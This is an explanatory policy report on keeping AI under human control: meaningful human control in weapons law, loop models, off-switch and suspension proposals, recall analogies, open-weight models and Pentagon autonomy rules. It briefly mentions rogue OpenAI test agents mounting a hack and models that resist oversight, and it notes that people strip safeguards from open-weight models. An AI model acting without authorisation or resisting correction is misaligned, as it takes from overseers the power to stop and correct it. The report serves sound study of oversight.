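# Human Control of AI as a National Policy Goal: Safeguards, Oversight Institutions and Coordination with Allies

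## What human control and collaborative oversight mean in national policy

Human control of artificial intelligence is people's ability to direct an AI system, intervene while it runs and stop it. Several governments now name it as a goal of national policy. But private companies build and run the most capable systems, so a state that wants people in control has to work through those companies or against them. Much of what governments tried in 2025 and 2026 was collaborative oversight, in which officials and developers share access, tests and information, by agreement or under a law.

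Both ideas are older than today's AI. Human control comes from an argument about armed drones, and collaborative oversight comes from the study of how states regulate business.

### From weapons to AI in general

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, with no person authorising the shot, would be a small technical step and could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, cites both statements. The group argued that a bare promise of human control excludes almost nothing, because nobody imagines a weapon for which humans set no parameters at all.

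Article 36 asked instead for *meaningful* human control, which it said has three requirements. The people responsible need information about the target area, why the system has picked out a particular object, and what the weapon will do there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that human control must at least mean more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

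These demands applied to each individual attack, but that qualification was soon dropped. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that people were using the phrase without saying whether they meant control over weapons, over their critical functions or over single attacks. By 2014 the phrase was central to UN talks on autonomous weapons, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*. No definition is generally accepted. The United States called the term subjective, and the Pentagon's weapons policy refers instead to human judgment.

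Such vagueness led diplomats at the UN talks to worry about "nominal" human control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the UK's defence laboratory, describes this as placing a person in the system to satisfy a policy, when that person has too little time, understanding or power to change anything and takes the blame when it goes wrong. The paper builds on earlier NATO work that broke human control into six matters of degree: how freely the operator can choose among courses of action, whether they can alter the system's behavior, how much time they have, how well they understand the situation, how well they understand the system, and how well they can predict what it will do. An operator can have a good deal of one and almost none of another, so "is there a human in control?" works poorly as a yes-or-no question.

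The most exact account comes from two philosophers at Delft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it could have responded to strong reasons against it, and when that process is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbor needs help fails the first test. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as one more part of the process, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

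- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

When a car drives itself with a person at the wheel, the relevant human reason is to avoid hitting anything. In 2016 a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for part of the sky, and the driver died. The car failed to track this reason. Thousands of uneventful miles beforehand would not change that, because tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by sorting the backgrounds, since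 most of the wolves had been photographed in snow.

Tracing can fail in the same car even when it drives well. For example, the engineers may know that its cameras struggle in low sun but assume that the driver will take over, while the driver knows that the law holds drivers responsible but believes that the car can cope. Tracing requires someone who understands both the car's limits and their own responsibility for it, and here nobody does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. For cars, their remedies include training and licensing drivers, as well as separate lanes, which help with tracking by keeping the car away from situations it cannot handle.

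The people whose reasons an AI system tracks can be legislators rather than its operators, as when a self-driving car follows the traffic code over its owner's interpretation of it. Human control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, and is guilty for that reason. Governments that secure human control therefore still have to decide who should have it.

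### In, on and over the loop

Officials usually describe a person's place in an automated process in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system repeatedly takes in information, decides and acts. For example, a company might let an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, pay its bills. A clerk *in the loop* approves each payment. A clerk *on the loop* watches the payments go out and can halt them. A finance director *over the loop* sets a spending limit and a list of permitted payees, then reviews the month's payments as a whole.

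Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a review of research on supervising automated systems, give reasons not to rank these from safest to least safe. People in the loop often end up approving decisions as a formality, in systems that weren't designed to take their judgment into account. People on the loop have to notice an error and react before it causes harm, and alert fatigue or the speed of the system can prevent this. Oversight from over the loop (their nearest term is "human-above-the-loop") can fail because institutions are slow or because nobody identifies a failure. Boardman and McNeish add that there may be too many systems for the available people to watch, in which case limits set in advance may be the only feasible form of control.

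Software is the most important case for AI developers. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time human oversight is not meaningful when a language model changes the code of a complex system, because even the system's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Automated tests and formal proofs work better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Requiring a person to approve every change to such a codebase would probably add little safety.

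### Control and oversight

Laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood criticize several texts for this, including the European Union's AI Act, which makes human oversight a legal duty. They distinguish the two by timing and level. Control is operational and is applied before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what has happened or works at the level of policy and governance. It detects failures, helps to correct them and gives people a reason to avoid future ones.

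Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws, counts as oversight even when it takes place before release. Finding a flaw prevents nothing until somebody fixes it, which is why Manheim and Homewood say that preventive oversight always requires control as well. The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on how one defines the system. An inspector at the end of a factory line oversees the system if it consists only of the machines, but is part of its control if it includes the whole plant.

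Under these definitions, governments oversee AI systems but rarely control them. This is true even of a suspension power, the legal authority to halt the use or release of a system until its developer fixes a problem. A suspension order is an act of governance, and it has no effect unless someone at the company has a working way to switch the system off. Conversely, a company may have reliable ways to shut a system down while no outsider knows when to demand their use. Both control and oversight depend on someone being able to detect the failure, and Manheim and Homewood doubt that the two together will suffice for many of the autonomous systems that developers now propose.

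### Losing control suddenly or by degrees

A country can lose control of AI within a week, when a system acts without authorisation and faster than people can respond. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions one such episode, a hack by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents in July 2026. Such failures are frightening, but states already have tools suited to them. Each is an event with a date, so investigators can reconstruct it, a law can require the company to report it, and an official can order a halt.

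The other route is gradual, so no single date marks it. People hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until the institutions they nominally run no longer depend on their judgment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that this will happen the "silent consensus" of the AI industry. He told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and urged them to reject it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at a large lab. He did not want humanity to end up ruled by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence arrives. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of what an industry thinks, though it closely fits Ball's description.

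The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a less deliberate loss of control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him imagining that in five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. In that scenario, the people in charge would keep their offices and formal powers but lose the understanding that makes control meaningful.

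Suspension powers and incident reports do little to prevent a gradual loss of human control. No single delegation of decisions to AI looks like an emergency, and a system gets harder to stop as a hospital or tax office comes to rely on it. A government worried about gradual loss of control has to decide in advance which decisions stay with people, and keep enough people trained to make them.

### For now, or for good

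"Under human control" can mean for now or permanently, and policy statements rarely specify which. Anthropic has given an unusually full argument for the first reading. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its models, asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above even its broader ethics "during the current period of development". The reason it gives is that imperfect training may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken beliefs without its knowing, so people need to be able to notice and correct such errors before they spread.

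The argument rests on four cases. If a model has good values and accepts oversight, very little is lost, since the two will seldom conflict in important ways. If its values are bad but it accepts oversight, people can prevent a disaster. A model with good values that resists oversight may do no harm, but only because its makers were lucky. A model with bad values that resists oversight could be a catastrophe. Nobody can yet verify a model's values, so accepting oversight is worth the small loss. Askell and Carlsmith would let the model object and refuse to take part, so long as it does not lie, sabotage or hide to avoid correction. They expect to extend its autonomy as research makes trust possible.

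The insurance argument for human control applies only until verification works, so someone must decide when it does. Anthropic has the final say over Claude's oversight through its own official processes. Government regulation can influence those processes from outside, but control rests primarily with the company.

In November 2026, AI leaders disagreed publicly about whether the period should ever end. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of that view argue by analogy that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical,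 safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency.

Amodei wrote the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro reports that he distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often welcomes. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed the earlier remarks.

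The report about employees rests on unnamed sources and gives little information about company policy. Amodei's remarks are on the record, and most of them fit his distinction, but one fits badly. In a 2024 essay he sketched an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He offered this only as a possibility and added that the systems' judgment could derive from human values, but distributing a society's income is government by most definitions. The line between task and government is also less clear than the car example suggests. Deciding one welfare claim is a task, for example, but a system that decides every claim is making welfare policy.

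The opposite camp is also vague. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But the limits would be "evolving", and developers could pass each capability threshold by demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, took this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards could constrain developers if an outsider judged the demonstration.

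### Between self-regulation and command

Scholars of regulation have long asked how regulators should deal with companies that know far more than they do. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave an influential answer in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator persuades. If a firm does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to civil penalties, then to criminal prosecution, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's license. When the firm cooperates again, the regulator moves back down. Most cases stay at the base because firms know the regulator can move up to the harshest penalties.

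Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the bottom and state command, through fixed rules and punishments, at the top. Between them is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes rules for its own circumstances, the regulator approves them, and the state punishes breaches. Collaborative oversight of AI belongs in this middle level, though much of it so far is closer to self-regulation. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it. This access is generous, but it rests on a promise, and if a company withdrew it, a government without a law to enforce it would have no stronger measure to use.

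AI also strains the pyramid because escalating step by step assumes there will be time for a second offense. A sudden, large failure may not leave that time, which is an argument for having the power at the top of the pyramid ready before anyone needs it, even if officials almost never use it.

Working closely with companies risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Even without bribery, a regulator that depends on a firm for data, technical staff and perhaps its officials' next jobs can come to see things the firm's way. Ball's move from the White House to OpenAI illustrates how easily people pass between government and industry, though it is not evidence of capture. Manheim and Homewood list reliance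 on oversight bodies under industry influence among the ways supervision fails.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognized that the close relationship that lets regulators and firms cooperate also makes regulatory capture more likely. They proposed giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiating table and the same right to go to court. Sharing information is the difficult part for AI, because a test that shows how a model could help to build a weapon should not circulate freely.

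Four questions help in judging any arrangement between a state and an AI developer:

1. *What can the government see?* Results that a company chooses to send are worth less than a badge and a laptop.
2. *What can it stop?* The answer may cover a release, a particular use or the training of the next model, and it depends on whether the switch works.
3. *On what authority?* A company can walk away from a promise, and a president can withdraw an order more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.
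4. *Who checks the checker?* It might be a court, a legislature, a rival agency or the public, provided that they can learn enough to disagree.

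## A 2025 proposal to the White House: shutdown mechanisms, suspension powers and a lead institute

In early 2025 the White House asked the public for advice on its AI Action Plan, a strategy President Trump had ordered that January to keep the United States dominant in AI. One reply, *A Strategic Vision for US AI Leadership* (Kennedy, 2025), named human control and "collaborative government oversight" as national goals. Mark Kennedy, who directed an institute on strategic competition at the Wilson Center in Washington, wrote it in a personal capacity. He asked for two strong measures, a requirement that AI systems have an off switch and a government power to suspend unsafe ones, but otherwise wanted very little regulation.

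### The seven steps on control and the four on companies

Kennedy lists seven steps to keep AI under human control:

1. The US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body (renamed later in 2025), should lead independent risk assessments of high-risk models and work closely with industry.
2. AI systems must have fail-safe mechanisms that let people deactivate them immediately if they depart from their intended functions or pose a security risk. Kennedy considers this most critical for autonomous weapons, financial trading, infrastructure control and medical diagnosis.
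3. The government should be able to suspend a system temporarily when it poses a serious safety or security risk and the industry's own safeguards have failed. The developer would have to correct the problem before the system went back into high-risk settings.
4. The United States should shape global safety standards, which would stay voluntary and adaptable, through bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
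5. It should invest in research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, and on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model.
6. It should explore agreements with China and Russia against the misuse of AI in nuclear command, without limiting American defense AI.
7. The Defense Department should build human judgment into its systems at the design stage, because automated warfare leaves less room for a person to intervene in every decision.

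The seventh step is hard to reconcile with another passage, in which Kennedy wants a person in the loop for autonomous weapons. He expects that phrase to increasingly mean judgment built into the design. By the usual definitions, that puts the person over the loop rather than in it.

Kennedy's four steps on corporate oversight are mostly about industrial strength. He wants the government to work with AI firms on defense and cybersecurity while preventing partnerships that compromise American interests. It would also keep markets competitive by avoiding unnecessary regulation, expand the computing power and data available to universities and entrepreneurs, and help firms develop voluntary safety frameworks. Only the last step concerns safety, and none has an outsider check a company's work, which is what oversight ordinarily means. On bias in AI, Kennedy wants to avoid "costly and restrictive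 government audits".

### What a required off switch involves

Kennedy's suspension power depends on his shutdown requirement, since a suspension order only works if the system can be turned off. But immediate deactivation is hard to write into law because some systems may not be safe to stop abruptly. A doctor can read a scan when a diagnostic tool is shut down, but a trading program stopped in the middle of the day may leave large positions unmanaged, and a power grid may depend from second to second on the software that controls it. For such systems, a law would have to require a safe fallback, such as manual control by trained staff. It would also have to specify who may trigger the shutdown and how often someone must test it.

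The trigger is also hard to define. A departure from intended function is recognizable, at least in principle, in a system built to read mammograms. But a general-purpose model writes code, gives medical advice and plans holidays, and its developer never specifically intended most of its uses. Kennedy also doesn't say who would detect a departure. His lead institute would assess models, but he gives it no role in monitoring them after release.

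### How a vehicle recall works

Kennedy compares his proposed suspension power to the recalls run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for car owners, describes the recall process, which can be divided into four stages.

1. **Defect finding.** The agency screens complaints, manufacturers' data and tips, and investigates if it suspects a trend. A safety defect is one that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a whole group of vehicles. Investigations generally finish within 12 months. If a panel of the agency's experts agrees that a defect exists, the agency asks the manufacturer for a recall, and it can order one if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer may then go to court, where the agency bears the burden of proof.
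2. **Notice.** The manufacturer writes to every registered owner, using names from state motor vehicle offices, and explains the danger and how to get the repair.
3. **Remedy.** The manufacturer repairs the vehicle, replaces it or refunds the price, less depreciation. The agency monitors whether the remedy works and how many vehicles receive it.
4. **Return to use.** Under the U.S. Code, a dealer may not hand over a new vehicle under recall, and a rental company may not rent one out, until someone has fixed it. Rental companies have 24 hours to comply, or 48 for a notice that covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles.

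The ban on use in the fourth stage does not apply to private owners, who can generally ignore the recall letter and keep driving. A recall is mainly a duty to warn and repair, and the suspension Kennedy proposes would go well beyond that.

### A model that its developer hosts

Waymo's driverless taxis show how a recall works when one company controls every copy of the software. On May 18, 2026, seven of the taxis drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on June 8, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began installing new software on June 16, resumed freeway service on June 25 and had updated all its driverless vehicles by June 29. It sent no letters to owners because it owned all 3,871 cars.

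For the first three weeks, the protection came from Waymo's own restriction, since the company had not yet decided on a recall. Waymo also restricted its cars first after one of them met a flooded road on April 20, narrowing the conditions in which they could drive that day and deciding on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Regulators can add pressure. In December 2025 NHTSA demanded details about Waymo cars that had illegally passed school buses, and the company filed what it called a voluntary recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that this recall did not take the cars off the road either.

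A developer that hosts an AI model has much the same power over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a developer can do after release: monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model. A repair can reach every user at once. The developer could also disable one dangerous capability and leave the rest running, provided the block held.

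Finding the defect is the hard part. Carmakers must meet federal performance standards for brakes, tires and lights, but Kennedy names no equivalent for AI and wants global standards to be voluntary. A model might also be retired before a year-long investigation ends. Even with clear standards, finding defects takes staff, and NHTSA has said its defects office has more than 90. Returning a model to use is also harder than returning a car, because fixing one fault can introduce another, so someone has to test the model again. Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready for the freeway, but under Kennedy's suspension an outsider would presumably decide. The lead institute is the obvious candidate, though he doesn't give it the job.

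### A model that people have downloaded

Developers cannot reliably recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Researchers may still find a defect, but no register lists who holds copies. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Hosting sites can remove the model, which makes casual misuse harder, but determined people can find a copy elsewhere.

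*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released with open weights in August 2025, had over 3 million downloads a month. A built-in off switch would probably not help, because people who have a copy of a model can trivially disable the safety tools that come with it. People have already trained thousands of open text models specifically to remove safeguards.

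Car law suggests a partial remedy. It bars dealers and rental companies from handing over unrepaired vehicles, and a suspension order could likewise apply to the cloud companies and other businesses that run an open model in the United States. Most would obey, but the order would not stop a criminal with a private copy and would have little force over hosts abroad.

Control over open models therefore has to come mostly before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and monitors uptake at each step. It also covers watermarks in the weights, which help investigators trace modified copies, though people can defeat them with some effort. The *Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* would keep frontier systems closed and leave less capable ones open, to preserve benefits such as private use and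 independent auditing. Kennedy asks only for "safeguards to prevent misuse of open-weight AI". He does not specify these safeguards or connect them to the suspension power he proposes.

### Mandatory switches and voluntary frameworks

Kennedy wants shutdown mechanisms to be mandatory but safety frameworks to be voluntary. These demands appear to conflict, since any serious safety framework should include a way to shut a system down.

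They fit together better if stopping a system is treated as separate from making it safe. The state would require a working shutdown switch and have the power to order its use, because other people bear much of the harm when a company cannot stop its own system. It would let firms decide how to build safe models, since they know their systems better and can change their methods faster than a regulator can rewrite rules. Kennedy's text supports this reading, since he calls suspension a last resort for when industry mechanisms fail.

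On that reading, Kennedy's position is coherent, but it omits the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. It keeps persuasion at the bottom and suspension near the top, and proposes no warnings or fines between them. A regulator with only those tools could do little about a company that was careless but not yet dangerous.

Kennedy also does not say how the government would learn that a system was dangerous. Recalls work partly because the law requires manufacturers to report the safety defects they find, and because investigators obtain manufacturers' records of crashes, injuries and warranty claims. Kennedy adopts the sanction used in recalls but not the duty to report. If developers could withhold their test results, officials might learn of a danger only after it had done harm. A suspension power probably needs at least a reporting duty, which would mean the frameworks were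 no longer wholly voluntary.

Kennedy writes that the government must "retain" authority to suspend AI systems, but he names no law that grants it. He also does not say which official would issue a suspension order, on what evidence, for how long, or whether the developer could appeal. These questions became practical in June 2026, when a government order took two Anthropic models offline.

### The Harvard alternative

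*Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), proposed another way for government and industry to work together a month before Kennedy's submission. Its "dynamic governance" model has three parts. Government and industry write evaluation standards together. Independent auditors check AI systems against those standards. Legislatures, existing agencies and courts decide who is liable when a system fails. The results inform the next version of the standards.

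This would fill much of the gap in the middle of Kennedy's plan. In a worked example on the energy use of data centers, the standards start as voluntary and later become subject to audit. A company that fails an audit could lose research funding or tax incentives, pay a fine or have to make corrections. Carvão and colleagues cite Energy Star, the federal label for efficient appliances, as a similar program. It relied on manufacturers to certify their own products until 2011, when the Environmental Protection Agency began to require outside certification because government auditors had exposed weaknesses the year before.

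But the penalties in the example do not include halting a system, and Carvão and colleagues expect the audit market to take decades to mature. An emergency power could be ready much sooner. They pay more attention to regulatory capture than Kennedy, who wants his institute close to industry but proposes no protection against capture. Their safeguards include places for civil society and smaller firms, disclosure of contacts between regulators and companies, and a waiting period before officials take industry jobs.

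The proposal draws on 46 interviews, half with members of Congress or their staff and half with industry leaders. One employee of a leading AI lab said the lab ran tests with the US institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory, including tests for catastrophic risks that it probably could not legally run alone. Access to such tests gives a company a practical reason to cooperate voluntarily. Many congressional staff considered the institute underfunded. Most thought it did good work within its mandate but hesitated to expand its role, which Kennedy's plan might require.

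Some staffers believed that companies were content with no federal law, but industry leaders often asked for clear federal standards to replace differing state rules. Companies risk little by asking while Congress is passing nothing, so these requests may not show much real demand. The interviewees were anonymous and chosen for their seniority, so they are a poor guide to how common any view was.

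The count of bills is firmer evidence. Members of the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025 introduced 150 AI bills, and Democrats were the lead sponsors of 99. Committees reported out 17, and none of the 150 became law. Congress enacted only 3% of all bills introduced, but at that rate 150 bills would have produced four or five laws, so the low overall output that many interviewees first blamed does not seem to fully explain the result. Congress passed some AI provisions in its annual defense act, but they did not regulate the industry. Over the same period, states enacted more than 100 of the 636 AI bills introduced in their legislatures.

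Carvão and colleagues say that their model needs action by Congress, and a general shutdown requirement would almost certainly need it too. One staffer told them that Congress is most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem". If so, Congress would probably create a suspension power only after an emergency in which the government needed one.

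## Human judgment over military force: Pentagon policy and the dispute with Anthropic

Human control has been written national policy for longer in military force than in any other area, and the Pentagon wrote that policy without waiting for Congress. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, and the department rewrote it in January 2023. But because a single official can issue such a policy, a later official can rewrite or waive it. This weakness mattered in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether the company could set its own limits on military use of its models.

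### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It classifies weapons by the operator's role once the weapon is active. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

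The directive bans none of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, stresses that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It also stresses that human judgment means people deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not controlling it manually. An officer who sends a drone into a defined area for half an hour to destroy any enemy radar it finds could satisfy the rule without seeing the radar.

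Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or ask an operator for instructions. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

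Several kinds of weapon can skip the senior review, though not ordinary testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they target equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting equipment;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

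The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed systems. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also leaves out the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

The testing rules are far more detailed than Kennedy's proposal for an off switch. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary working to defeat it, and look for unexpected behavior. When engineers change the software, someone must check that the safety features still work. Before an autonomous weapon passes its second review, tests must show that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

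A weapon's classification depends partly on how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, so in practice it is semi-autonomous. The directive requires approval before commanders lift a restriction of that kind, so the restriction works only if they observe it in wartime.

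The directive's definitions also become less clear in combat. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks. An example in Just Security describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

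Outsiders have little means of checking how well any of this works. Congress requires a yearly report on autonomous weapons through 2029, notice within 30 days of any change to the directive and, under the defense act for fiscal year 2026, notice of waivers, but the public sees much less. In October 2026 NPR covered a report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. According to the article, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The finding is relevant to autonomous weapons because the directive requires them to comply with the Pentagon's AI principles, but it does not show that any of them escaped senior review.

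### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest public version.

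Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. He warned in a letter, made public in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could lose access to allies' bases and airspace after such incidents, so an adversary would have a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing them.

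The military is also in a hurry to field drones. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want the command to start operating by October 1, 2027. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

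That article describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would write the senior review and the human judgment rule into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them on its own. Weapons would need a way for operators to supervise them, a way to stop them and a fail-safe for manual control. They would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

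### Judgment or control

Many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", the standard that Article 36 proposed for autonomous weapons in 2013. American officials chose "appropriate" judgment because it is flexible. In 2016, American diplomats told the UN that the wording was deliberately vague, according to Just Security. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function. For example, a ship's crew under missile attack may not have time to approve each interception, while officers planning a strike may have days to deliberate.

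Major Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt the stricter term for AI in targeting. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) first argues against describing human control in terms of a "loop". A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Classifying the Air Force's planned uncrewed aircraft, which will take direction from a human pilot, is just as arbitrary. The loop terms also set no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, and they can lead officials to add a person at the last step while ignoring earlier human decisions.

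DiNapoli would instead ask how, and to what extent, people keep control over the whole process of developing, selecting and attacking targets. They could use different means of control at different stages. He argues that the Pentagon in effect already applies such a standard, but in scattered pieces.

The point about earlier decisions seems right to me on the evidence of the directive itself, which covers weapons but not

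 the software that recommends targets. Just Security notes that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps that come before anyone fires. An officer could approve every strike, as the directive allows, while choosing from a list that nobody has time to check.

The best defense of the looser wording is that requiring human control at the moment of attack can lead to more deaths. A second US government paper from 2018 argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians. Jamming can also cut a drone's link to its operator, so a rule that required the link would exclude such weapons where soldiers most need them. The word "judgment" keeps responsibility with the commander who chose to use the weapon, without implying that somebody can steer it throughout. "Meaningful" control is also no better defined than "appropriate"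 judgment.

The two standards might approve many of the same weapons, because DiNapoli would let people establish control at the design stage. The main difference is that "meaningful" implies a minimum, whereas an "appropriate" level of judgment could be very low. Detailed requirements probably matter more than either adjective. The Senate committee's draft keeps the word "judgment" but requires something closer to control. The bill it largely follows, U.S. Senate (2026), would require personnel to "consistently monitor" every deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, which would be hard with a drone built to work without a radio link.

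### Nuclear weapons

Human control has its widest support in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the public American rule weakened in 2026. A White House framework from October 2024, which DiNapoli quotes, barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That December, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defense act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

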